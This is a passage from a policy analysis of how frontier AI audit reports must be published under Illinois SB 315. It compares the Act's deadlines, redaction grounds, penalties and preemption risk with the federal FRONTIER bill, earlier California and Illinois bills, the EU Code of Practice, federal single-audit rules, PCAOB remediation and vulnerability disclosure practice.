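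No court has considered any of these arguments. Judging by its wording alone, section 10(f) should deter developers from lying about the audit, but it may do little to prevent a summary that is accurate but one-sided. Much of this problem would disappear if the Act required the summary to list every material deviation.

### Keeping the unredacted report

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is ...". This makes it possible to check an old redaction or summary against the original, for instance in a lawsuit after an accident.

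It is unclear which model the clause refers to, because the audit covers a company and not a single model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the retention period as the life of "the model" plus five years, which suggests a particular model. If that means the models on offer at the time of the audit, a developer that withdrew the last of them at the end of 2030 could destroy its 2028 report at the end of 2035. But "a frontier model" could also mean any frontier model, in which case a developer that still had one on the market in 2040 would have to keep the 2028 report until at least 2045. The broader reading fits the words better and puts almost no burden on the developer.

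A further problem is that a model a company uses only internally might never count as deployed, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for research and evaluation. However, section 10(g) separately requires a developer that redacts a document it publishes under section 10 to keep the removed information for at least five years.

### Penalties and who can sue

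A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalties apply if it fails to commission an audit, publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a forbidden statement.

These are small amounts for the companies involved. Even for a developer with revenue just over the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue and $3 million about 0.6 percent. The Act doesn't say whether each day of delay is a new violation. It does set a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file its disclosure statement, so a court might conclude that lawmakers did not intend a daily penalty for late audit reports. On that reading, a developer that withheld its first report for a year would risk no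 more than $1 million for the delay. Bad publicity and the auditor's comments the following year may matter more to it than the fine.

A developer that breaks its framework violates the Act, so publishing an audit report that describes a material deviation could also give the attorney general the basis for a case. The developer therefore has a reason to argue with its auditor about whether a lapse is material. The auditor faces no penalty under the Act for a careless or overly generous report, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

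Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The money goes to a state fund. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that this fund also receives settlements and penalties from consumer-protection and corporate lawsuits. Under Section 25, the Act creates no private right of action, so a customer or a rival cannot sue a developer for failing to publish. Section 30 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, which supports the view that an injured person could still use a published report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

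The attorney general may have trouble discovering a misleading summary, since the state normally sees only the redacted report, but employees could report one. The Act forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the Act and they tell the attorney general. This could protect a safety researcher who has read the full report and discloses that the summary misstates it. The person who drafted the summary may work in communications and fall outside that group, but the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who report violations in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

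### How the clause changed in May 2026

When SB 315 was introduced in January 2025, it made only technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen added the audit duty on May 11, 2026, by replacing the whole text with the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Eight days later she replaced the whole text again with the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which gave the publication clause its final wording.

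| | May 11 version | May 19 version, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty begins | 2027 | 2028 |
| Publication deadline | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| Place of publication | Not specified | The developer's website |
| Summary | None | High-level summary of the findings |
| Verdict | Detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply | Whether the developer substantially complied |
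| Lapses in the report | Any that the auditor identified | Material deviations, with an explanation and rationale |
| Information about the audit | Lead auditor's signature | Signature, names, conflicts of interest, methods and type of evidence |
| State access on request | Redactions only where federal law requires them | The same grounds for redaction as in the public version |

Both versions required an assessment of internal controls and allowed the same penalties. The May 19 version added the rules on the auditor's competence and financial independence.

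The changes helped public readers by adding a deadline and details about methods and conflicts. Without the deadline, a developer could have delayed a bad report for months by claiming that it was still preparing the redactions. The details make a weak audit easier to spot. But readers lost the May 11 version's requirement that the report list every lapse the auditor identified, even small ones that might form a pattern over several years. The state lost the most, because the earlier version would have let officials read a nearly complete report.

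Two smaller amendments followed. The third removed a sentence about local governments' powers, and the fourth removed two sentences about companies that modify someone else's frontier model. Neither changed the audit clause, but the fourth affects who has to commission an audit. The deleted sentences would have made clear that the original developer is not responsible for an unaffiliated company's modified version, and that the modifying company is responsible if it meets the definition itself. The enacted law leaves both points to interpretation.

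According to LegiScan, the Senate adopted all four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5, two days after Edly-Allen had filed the final publication clause. The House passed the bill by 110 to 0 on May 27 without amending it further. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic, the group Secure AI, the emergency management agency and Senate Republicans took part in the negotiations that moved the date to 2028. It does not identify who asked for the 30-day deadline, the summary or the narrower access for the state.

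### Official guidance

Neither the emergency management agency nor the attorney general appears to have issued guidance on the audit clause since July 2026. FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, a preview of the laws that take effect in January, mentions the audits but no instructions for developers.

The Act requires the agency to create a way to report incidents, provide a form for disclosure statements and designate any equivalent federal laws, but it does not specifically require the agency to explain what a high-level summary must contain or how an auditor should judge substantial compliance. The agency must also send the General Assembly and the governor a report by January 1, 2029, and every year after that, recommending any changes to the Act. The first report may come too soon to draw on much experience, since a developer that receives its audit report in mid-December 2028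 can wait until mid-January to publish it.

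## How do other laws and bills treat publication?

Lawmakers in other states proposed public AI audits before Illinois did. California's legislature passed a bill with yearly audits in 2024, a committee there tried again in 2025, and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had an audit clause. None of these clauses became law. The main proposal now is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which copies much of the Illinois text and adds a more demanding review for the biggest companies. It would also give a federal official the complete report. Some earlier bills would similarly have given it to a state attorney general. Illinois is unusual in giving the state only the redacted version.

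### The bills that came first

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2026. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, roughly what Illinois calls a frontier AI framework, and publish a redacted copy. It had to publish a new version within 30 days of any material change. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that is confidential under state or federal law. The attorney general could read the full protocol on request, but it would have been exempt from the state's public records law.

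SB 1047 handled the auditor's report in much the same way. The attorney general could ask for the unredacted version, which was exempt from public records requests, and the developer had to keep it for as long as "the covered model" was available plus five years. The bill attached its duties to particular models, so it was fairly clear when the five years began. Its wording may explain why the Illinois Act uses almost the same retention period for an audit of a whole company, where it is harder to apply.

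Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes part of his veto message. In that passage, he agreed that safety protocols were necessary but wanted a law based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He did not mention audits or publication in the quoted part.

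SB 53 was a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. In July 2025, the committee proposed amendments that would have required a yearly audit, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. SB 53 became law that September without an audit requirement.

The July text of California's SB 53 would also have required developers, when they released a model, to publish the results of any risk assessment by an outside contractor. They would have had to state whether the contractor was independent, how much access it had before release, and any limits on what it could tell the public or officials. Illinois requires only a summary that covers the role of outside evaluators.

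In Illinois itself, Representative Daniel Didech proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705), which as introduced did not require publication of the auditor's report. A large frontier developer would have had to keep the report for five years and let the attorney general inspect the unredacted version on request.

HB 4705 would have required the auditor to answer some useful questions: whether the developer's redactions in its published documents were reasonable, whether any of its statements might be false or misleading, and whether any part of its safety plan was too unclear to check. Vague plans are a problem for a compliance audit because it is hard to show that a developer broke a promise nobody can interpret. The public would have learned the auditor's answers only if an official chose to act on them. Illinois lawmakers instead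 enacted SB 315, which makes the report public but does not explicitly require the auditor to identify vague promises.

### Who would be covered by the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It developed from their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft already included independent verification organizations (IVOs), the licensed bodies that would assess the biggest developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs.

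The bill defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as Illinois, but it sorts developers by money in a different way.

| | Illinois: large | Federal bill: large | Federal bill: very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, with affiliates | Over $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Over $50 million in the preceding 36 months | Over $5 billion in the preceding 36 months |
| Spending on AI development | No test | At least $1 billion in the same 36 months | At least $10 billion in the same 36 months |
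| Outside review | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, and an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
| Reviewer | Auditor chosen by the developer | Auditor chosen by the developer | The same, plus a licensed IVO |

The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that sell very little. A company that earns $20 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on research over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not in Illinois. Conversely, an established software company with revenue of $600 million might train a single frontier model and spend less than $1 billion on AI development in three years. Illinois would require it to publish an audit, and the federal bill would not.

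The Under Secretary could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If dangerous models became much cheaper to develop, Congress would have to change the law to cover their developers.

### The yearly audit

For large developers, the federal audit closely follows the Illinois one. The auditor's report must include almost the same seven items, from the verdict on substantial compliance to the lead auditor's signature. The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary conspicuously on its website. The framework and the audit are both due one year after enactment, so the federal audit has the same awkward start as the Illinois one.

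The federal audit, however, would cover only compliance with the developer's framework, not the other duties that an Illinois auditor checks. The next federal auditor would therefore not have to mention that a developer had published its last report late.

The federal bill is also weaker on misleading summaries. Its ban on false or misleading statements covers only the transparency reports that developers publish when they release models, and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. The ban therefore doesn't cover a misleadingly positive summary of a bad audit. A state might still be able to challenge such a summary under its ordinary consumer-protection law, because the bill does not override generally applicable state laws.

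The biggest difference for readers is that the federal bill lets the developer remove more. It has the familiar grounds of trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws, but it adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are largely what an audit of a frontier AI framework covers. An auditor might find, for example, that a filter meant to block questions about pathogens was switched off for six days. In Illinois, the developer could remove this finding only by arguing that publication would reveal a trade secret or endanger security, or that another law required its removal. Under the federal bill, it could also argue that the finding describes a risk-prevention mechanism, even if it had repaired the filter months ago and attackers could learn nothing from the finding. The Under Secretary could narrow this ground by setting standards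 for justifying redactions, but the bill does not require any.

The government would see more than the public, because a developer that redacts a published document must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This is hard to reconcile with another clause, which gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general access on request to a redacted version of the audit report. The most likely reading is that the Under Secretary automatically gets the full report and the attorney general does not, but the drafters may have copied the access clause from Illinois without noticing the conflict.

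If so, at least one official could compare the full report with what the company published. The bill exempts the IVOs' reports, but not the yearly audit report, from freedom-of-information requests. If a journalist requested the audit report, the department would have to rely on the general exemptions in federal law to withhold it.

### Assessments by a licensed body

A very large developer must commission the yearly audit and also hire an IVO to review whether its framework, management and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

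There is no agreed way to make that comparison. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods in its license application, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. The reports must describe the methods, which helps expert readers. But two IVOs could reach different verdicts on similar safeguards because they measured them differently, at least until the Under Secretary sets detailed minimum requirements.

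An IVO must report at least once every six months and can report more often if the risks are changing quickly. The developer must publish each report and a high-level summary within 30 days. With the yearly audit, the public would get at least three reports a year on each very large developer.

These reports would be harder to delay or water down than Illinois audit reports. The IVO sends each one to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government has the unredacted version before the developer starts redacting and knows when the 30 days began. The report must describe any material limit on the IVO's access, which Brundage and colleagues recommended and Illinois does not require. The developer can redact only as far as is reasonably necessary, but the allowed grounds again include risk-prevention mechanisms. The public version can also leave out material placed in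 a confidential annex, as long as it describes the character of what is missing. An official who thinks a redaction goes too far can ask the Under Secretary to review it.

The licensing rules also give an IVO a reason to put its criticisms in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if a model the IVO verified turns out not to have acceptable safeguards. The IVO can avoid this if it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure happened because the developer did not make the fix. An auditor in Illinois has no comparable incentive. But an IVO worried about its license might list every conceivable weakness, making the serious ones harder to find.

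Some important documents could stay private. If new evidence shows that a favorable finding is no longer valid, the IVO must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, but only the regular reports must be published. If an IVO concluded in February that a company's safeguards had stopped working, its favorable finding from January could remain on the company's website, uncorrected, until the next regular report in July. The developer's written response to the recommended fixes and the IVO's opinion of that response would not have to be published either.

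If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, large developers would have to hire their first compliance auditors by March 1, 2028. The Under Secretary would have until late August 2027 to write the licensing rules. A very large developer would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO with enough capacity receives its license. If that happened in January 2028, the developer could wait until January 2029, and the first public assessment might not appear until that summer.

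### What a late report could cost

Under the federal bill, a developer that breaks the publication rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that publishes its audit report 40 days late could therefore face up to $40 million in penalties.

| | Maximum penalty for 40 days' delay |
|---|---|
| Federal bill | $40 million |
| Illinois, if the delay is one violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |
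| Illinois, if each day is a separate violation | $118 million |

The last figure assumes $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 39, but a court would probably not count the days separately. The realistic comparison is therefore between $40 million and at most $3 million. These figures are all maximums, and a court could impose much less.

The bill sets the same maximum daily penalty for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion as for one just over the threshold for large developers. A total penalty of $40 million would be 0.2 percent of the larger company's annual revenue, which it might accept to keep a damaging report private during a funding round or a product launch. The smaller company may have earned little more than $50 million in three years, so the same penalty would take about 80 percent of that.

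The power to get a court order may matter more than the fine, because a company that paid the fine and kept the report private would still be defying the order. The US attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to publish, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports under the bill.

### Would the federal bill replace the Illinois duty?

As introduced, the bill would probably block Illinois SB 315. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Illinois could argue that an obligation already in force when the bill passed was not "new". But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 315 among the laws the clause is aimed at, along with SB 53 and the RAISE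 Act.

The bill sets no later effective date for this clause, which could create a gap in audit requirements. If the bill became law on December 1, 2027, the Illinois audit duty would end a month before it was due to begin, and developers would have until December 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal rules. The software company with $600 million in revenue and modest spending on AI would not need an audit, because Illinois could no longer require one and the federal bill would not.

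The bill's June draft would have restricted state rules for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan attributes the narrower July clause to feedback from groups such as Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill. In November, Trahan went further and released a summary of an updated version. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that version would set a federal floor, so state laws with stronger protections would survive. The text had not appeared by the end of November.

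It would be hard to decide whether the Illinois Act is more protective than the July version of the federal bill. Illinois has a broader audit, fewer grounds for redaction and a ban on misleading statements that can apply to the developer's summary. The federal bill has larger fines, better access for the government and additional assessments by IVOs. If a court compared the two clause by clause, a developer might have to follow the Illinois limits on redaction and the federal rules on almost everything else. A court that compared them as a whole might reach a different result. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who would make this decision as an open question.

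If federal law set a floor, section 17 of the Illinois Act would also matter, because it lets the state's emergency management agency accept an equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act might not qualify, because section 17 calls for an audit of incident reporting. The bill's yearly audit would cover how a developer responds to incidents, which the framework must address, but the duty to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours is separate from the framework. If the agency accepted the federal law anyway, the public would still get a report within 30 days, possibly with more of it redacted.

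The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

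That result makes the July version of the preemption clause less likely to pass. Representative Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, opposes federal rules that would prevent states from setting stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. But President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government. Companies preparing for 2028 should probably plan for the Illinois rules.

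### The European approach

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks write a safety framework and a report on each model, and give both to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summarized versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and the Code sets no deadline in days. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Sensitive commercial information is closer to confidential business information than to trade secrets, so it covers more than the commercial ground for redaction in Illinois.

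The Code does not require an annual audit report like the one in Illinois, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require published audits of large online platforms.

### The rules compared

| Document | Publisher | Deadline | Permitted removals | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit report and summary | Large frontier developer | 30 days after receiving the report | Trade secrets, security, legal grounds | Law, with audits from 2028 |
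| FRONTIER Act audit report and summary | Large frontier developer | 30 days after receiving the report | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal grounds | Bill in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act IVO report and summary | Very large frontier developer | 30 days after receiving each report | The same, with personal information in place of legal grounds, and only as far as reasonably necessary | Bill in a House committee |
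| SB 1047 safety protocol | Developer of a covered model | Before training, and 30 days after a material change | Public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Outside risk assessments, SB 53 as of July 2025 | Large developer | By the release of the model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal grounds | Not in the final law |
| HB 4705 audit report | Nobody | None | Not applicable; the attorney general could read it all | Bill; Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
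| EU Code summaries of frameworks and model reports | Provider that signs the Code | No fixed number of days | Details that would weaken safeguards, sensitive commercial information | Voluntary code |

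## How soon after completion should a report be published?

A publication deadline combines a starting event with a period for publishing the report. Illinois and the federal FRONTIER bill both allow 30 days, and the EU gives large online platforms three months. The starting event often matters more than the length of the period, because months can pass before the period begins.

The Illinois General Assembly set deadlines that run from a different event for each document. The deadline for a revised framework runs from the date of the change. For an incident report, it runs from when the developer learns enough to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. For an audit report, it runs from when the developer receives the report from an auditor that it chose and pays.

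### What can happen before the report arrives

Suppose a developer releases a model at the start of January 2028, hires an auditor in the spring and receives the report on November 1. It must publish the report by December 1, eleven months after the release. The Act limits only the 30 days between receiving the report and publishing it. Halving that deadline to 15 days would make the report public about two weeks sooner.

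The wait could be much longer, because the Act sets no date for finishing the audit. A developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028, receive the report on June 1, 2029, and have until July 1 to publish it, 18 months after the release. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to have an audit performed, and could argue that an audit that continues indefinitely amounts to a failure. But the Act doesn't specify how long an audit can take before it counts as not performed. The yearly audit in the federal bill has the same weakness, because the bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit.

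The Act does not define receipt either. The report must carry the lead auditor's signature, so the deadline probably does not run from receipt of an unsigned draft. The developer could therefore comment on several drafts before the lead auditor signs. Some comments would correct mistakes, but others might only delay the report until after a product launch, and an auditor who hopes to keep the client may not object.

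A developer can also slow the audit by handing over documents late. Illinois gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The U.S. House bill would require "timely" access and extend it to staff and systems, which would make stalling easier to challenge. An Illinois auditor could get similar protection by writing a delivery date and a schedule for access into the contract.

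Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a developer met the 30-day deadline, because the Act does not require it to disclose when it received the report. A report published on December 20 could have arrived on November 20 or in August. The auditor may date the signature, but the Act doesn't require a date, and the state gets its copy from the developer rather than the auditor. A simple remedy would be to have the auditor notify the state on the day it delivers the report. The federal bill would require its independent verification organizations (IVOs) to send the government the report itself.

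### How quickly a report goes out of date

In 2025 and 2026, the biggest developers released new leading models every few months. At that pace, the model from January 2028 would probably have at least two successors by December. The public would have the developer's own transparency report on each successor, but might not have an auditor's view, because the Act does not specify what period the audit must cover.

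Some findings would still be useful. Suppose the auditor found that the January model's safety tests were incomplete and that the executive responsible for safety had no power to delay a launch. By December, few people might still use that model, but the executive's lack of power would matter for every later model until the company changed it. Brundage and colleagues' warning that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks applies mostly to technical findings. An Illinois audit largely covers how a company behaves, which changes more slowly than its models do.

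But even a finding that is still true can arrive too late to affect a decision. A hospital that adopted the model in February would have relied on it for ten months before reading about the incomplete tests. Buyers might find a short notice of material deviations, published in the summer, more useful than a complete report in December.

### A fixed outer limit

Recipients of US federal grants cannot postpone the deadline for submitting their audit results by waiting for the auditor. Universities, charities and local governments that spend enough federal money must have a yearly "single audit" of their accounts and their compliance with the grant rules. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, they must submit the results to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report or within nine months of the end of the audit period, whichever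 is earlier. The Clearinghouse publishes the results online, although Indian tribes can opt out.

To apply this rule to the AI example, the audit needs a defined period. Suppose it covers the first six months of 2028.

| Auditor's report arrives | Illinois deadline | Deadline under the grant rule |
|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2028 | December 1, 2028 | December 1, 2028 |
| June 1, 2029 | July 1, 2029 | April 2, 2029 |
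| Never | None | April 2, 2029 |

The nine months end on March 31, 2029, a Saturday, so the deadline moves to the following Monday. If the auditor delivers the report in November, this outer limit makes no difference. If the report arrives in June, the developer is already two months late and cannot use the auditor's delay as an excuse.

But nine months is too long for AI. If the audit covered all of 2028, the same rule would let the developer wait until October 1, 2029, almost 21 months after the January release. Lawmakers could keep the rule's structure but shorten the limit. If the limit were four months and the audit period ended on June 30, the developer would have to publish by October 31, 2028, a month earlier than in the original example.

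A fixed limit also makes lateness easy to spot, since anyone who knows when the audit period ended can work out the last possible date. ProcurementExpress' *2 CFR 200 § 200.512* describes a Head Start organization in Massachusetts that submitted its 2024 audit package on September 3, 2025, when it was due on July 31. The auditor recorded the delay as a finding in the next audit. The clearinghouse must also follow up with organizations it knows have not submitted.

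The federal government has treated the nine-month deadline as more important than the 30-day one. For fiscal periods ending in the first nine months of 2023, the Office of Management and Budget waived the 30-day deadline but kept the nine-month one, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *OMB Announcements*. If the 30-day limit in Illinois were waived, no deadline would remain.

The main objection to an outer limit is that the auditor might sign a thin report to meet it. This could be a serious problem in the first years, when Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to meet the Act's requirements for competence and independence (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the grant rules, a federal agency can extend the nine-month limit if it would place an undue burden on the recipient. A similar rule for AI would need an official with the power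 to grant extensions, and probably a published reason for each extension to keep them from becoming routine.

### What a developer does with the 30 days

A developer may need time after receiving the report to prepare redactions, correct factual errors and fix weaknesses before attackers can read about them.

The developer has to justify each type of redaction as well as make it, but it can start this work before the final report arrives if it has seen drafts. Seeing drafts also lets it point out factual errors before the auditor signs, which is the best time to correct them. If it finds a mistake later, either the auditor has to reissue the report or the developer has to publish a document it believes is wrong. The Act doesn't specify whether a reissued report restarts the 30 days. A sensible rule would keep the original date unless the correction was substantial.

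The best reason for a longer wait is to allow time for fixing weaknesses, but no single deadline suits every fix. A company can change a password policy in an afternoon, while rebuilding the system that controls access to its model weights might take half a year. Illinois relies on redaction instead, so one slow repair doesn't delay the rest of the report. But the Act doesn't require the developer to restore a redacted passage after the repair, so a passage that should be withheld for six months may never be published.

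### The federal timetable for fixing problems

The federal bill sets out a more detailed sequence for IVO reports on very large developers. After each regular report, the developer has 14 days to send the IVO a written account of what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By day 30, the developer must send the government a post-assessment report with the key findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish the IVO's report with a summary.

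Supplemental reports have a faster timetable. An IVO must issue one when a favorable finding no longer holds, when the fixes it recommended would no longer be enough, or when something the developer told the government has become inaccurate. The days in the table run from when the developer receives the report and assume that everyone uses the full time allowed.

| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
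|---|---|---|
| Developer sends its plan to the IVO | Day 14 | Day 7 |
| IVO gives its opinion of the plan | Day 21 | Day 14 |
| Developer responds to the government | Day 30 | Day 21 |
| Developer publishes the report | Day 30 | No duty to publish |

If a regular report arrived on November 1, the plan would be due by November 15, the opinion by November 22, and publication by December 1. The developer has to describe its fixes in this time but doesn't have to complete them, so a weakness could still be unfixed on the day of publication. The developer would then have to rely on redaction.

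The developer doesn't have to publish its plan or the IVO's opinion, so readers would learn what was wrong but not whether anyone was fixing it. A federal grant recipient has to submit a corrective action plan with its audit report, and the clearinghouse publishes both. The plan names a contact person and an expected completion date for each fix, or explains why the recipient disagrees with the finding. In the next year's package, the recipient must report what happened to each earlier finding. Readers can follow a problem from year to year, which would be hard to do with the federal or Illinois AI reports.

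A supplemental report may describe a serious weakness that the IVO discovered a week ago and the developer has not yet repaired, which is a plausible reason for not requiring its publication. If the danger is imminent, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. It makes sense to tell the government first in such a case.

Keeping the report private is harder to justify after the developer has fixed the problem. The next regular report might mention the problem, because the IVO has to certify that it has left out nothing material, but that could be months later. The developer could instead immediately publish one sentence saying that an earlier favorable finding no longer stands, and add the details after the repair. Attackers would learn from this notice that a weakness exists, but not where to look.

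Another clause in the bill shows how lawmakers could write such a rule. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may postpone its transparency report until the model's first ordinary release, as long as the government gets the report at the start. The delay for a supplemental report would likewise end when the reason for secrecy does, which is when the IVO confirms that the fix works, with a final deadline in case the developer never finishes it.

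The revised bill that Trahan's office summarized in November could still change this timetable.

### The case for waiting a year

US accounting firms get much longer to address some criticisms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies and writes a report on each inspection. Part I, on deficiencies in particular audits, is public from the start. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as training and supervision, which are meant to prevent bad audits. According to PCAOB's *Remediation*, these criticisms stay private unless the firm fails to address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

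The firm's deadline is counted from the date of the inspection report, which is set by the PCAOB, so the firm cannot postpone it by arguing over a draft. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes a process in which staff expect firms with yearly inspections to share a preliminary plan within 60 days. By month 12, the firm must show what it has done. The staff then consider whether the firm changed anything, whether the change addresses the criticism, how well it was designed, how far the firm has put it into practice, and whether it works. The Board makes the decision, and if it rules against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for a review. The PCAOB publishes the criticism only after that, so the public waits more than a year.

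The 12-month rule gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem, because doing so keeps the criticism from becoming public. If the criticism were going to be published anyway, the firm would be embarrassed whether or not it improved. Inspectors may also write more frankly about a firm's culture when they know that the firm will have a chance to respond before anyone else reads the criticism.

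PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* presents the decision to publish as a judgment on the firm's effort and progress during the 12 months after the report. The drawback is that the public never sees criticisms that the firm addressed, even if the weakness affected many audits in the meantime. The firm may not need to have finished fixing the weakness, because the Board can be satisfied with "reasonable progress". Criticisms that do become public describe the firm as it was more than a year earlier.

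It is difficult to measure whether the delay leads to better repairs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, applies the same rule to every firm the Board inspects, so there is no comparison group of firms whose quality-control criticisms became public immediately. A count of successful repairs would mostly show how often the Board was satisfied. PCAOB guidance suggests that some repairs don't last. The Board has stricter expectations for criticisms that recur, and it warns firms that a step it once accepted may not be enough if the problem persists.

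Inspection results also do not show whether the delay improves audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) examines a sharp fall in deficiency findings at the four largest accounting firms between 2024 and 2025, and puts the chance of a random improvement that large at 1 in 14,000. But the cause could be better auditing, a change in how the PCAOB inspects, or a more lenient regulator. The findings also come from Part I, which has no 12-month delay. There is therefore no good evidence that waiting improves audits, and the argument for it depends on the firms' incentives.

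The PCAOB's approach would be hard to copy in Illinois, where no public body sees the complete audit report or decides whether a developer has fixed a problem. A developer that decided for itself could keep almost any criticism private. The federal bill is closer to the PCAOB's approach, because an IVO would judge the fixes and the government would see its opinion. But a year is a long delay in this industry. If the report in the example arrived on November 1, 2028, readers would learn nothing about the delayed criticisms before November 2029, 22 months after the model's release.

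### Lessons from software flaws

Computer security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in someone else's software. If they publish immediately, criminals can use the flaw before the vendor repairs it, but a vendor told privately may do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor a set period to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. Many researchers publish at the end of that period even if the vendor has not finished, because others may already have found the same flaw and users need to protect themselves.

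The threat works because the researcher controls publication, but an auditor in Illinois usually won't have that control. To create the same incentive, a law would have to let the auditor or an official publish a withheld finding after a fixed period.

Most of an audit report would not need a 90-day delay. Findings that a company skipped a meeting or gave its safety chief too little authority would not help an attacker. The case for delay applies to the few passages that describe a weakness an attacker could exploit, such as a way around a filter or a gap in the protection of model weights. A developer could publish those passages once the weakness is fixed or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and the rest of the report within 30 days.

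The right delay for those passages also depends on how people access the model. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can repair a faulty filter for every user at once and publish soon afterward. If it has released the weights, it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Waiting for a repair would then achieve much less, and the people at risk might be better off knowing about the weakness early.

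## What makes publication conspicuous?

The Illinois Act requires a developer to "conspicuously publish" the audit report and summary on its website, but frameworks and transparency reports must be published "clearly and conspicuously". The Act defines neither phrase. A court could treat the omission of "clearly" as deliberate, because a developer can choose where to post an auditor's report but cannot make the auditor's prose clear. That reasoning doesn't fit the summary, which the developer writes. The omission may also be an accident, since lawmakers added the audit clause to a template from other states. The federal FRONTIER bill also uses the shorter phrase for audits and the longer one for frameworks.

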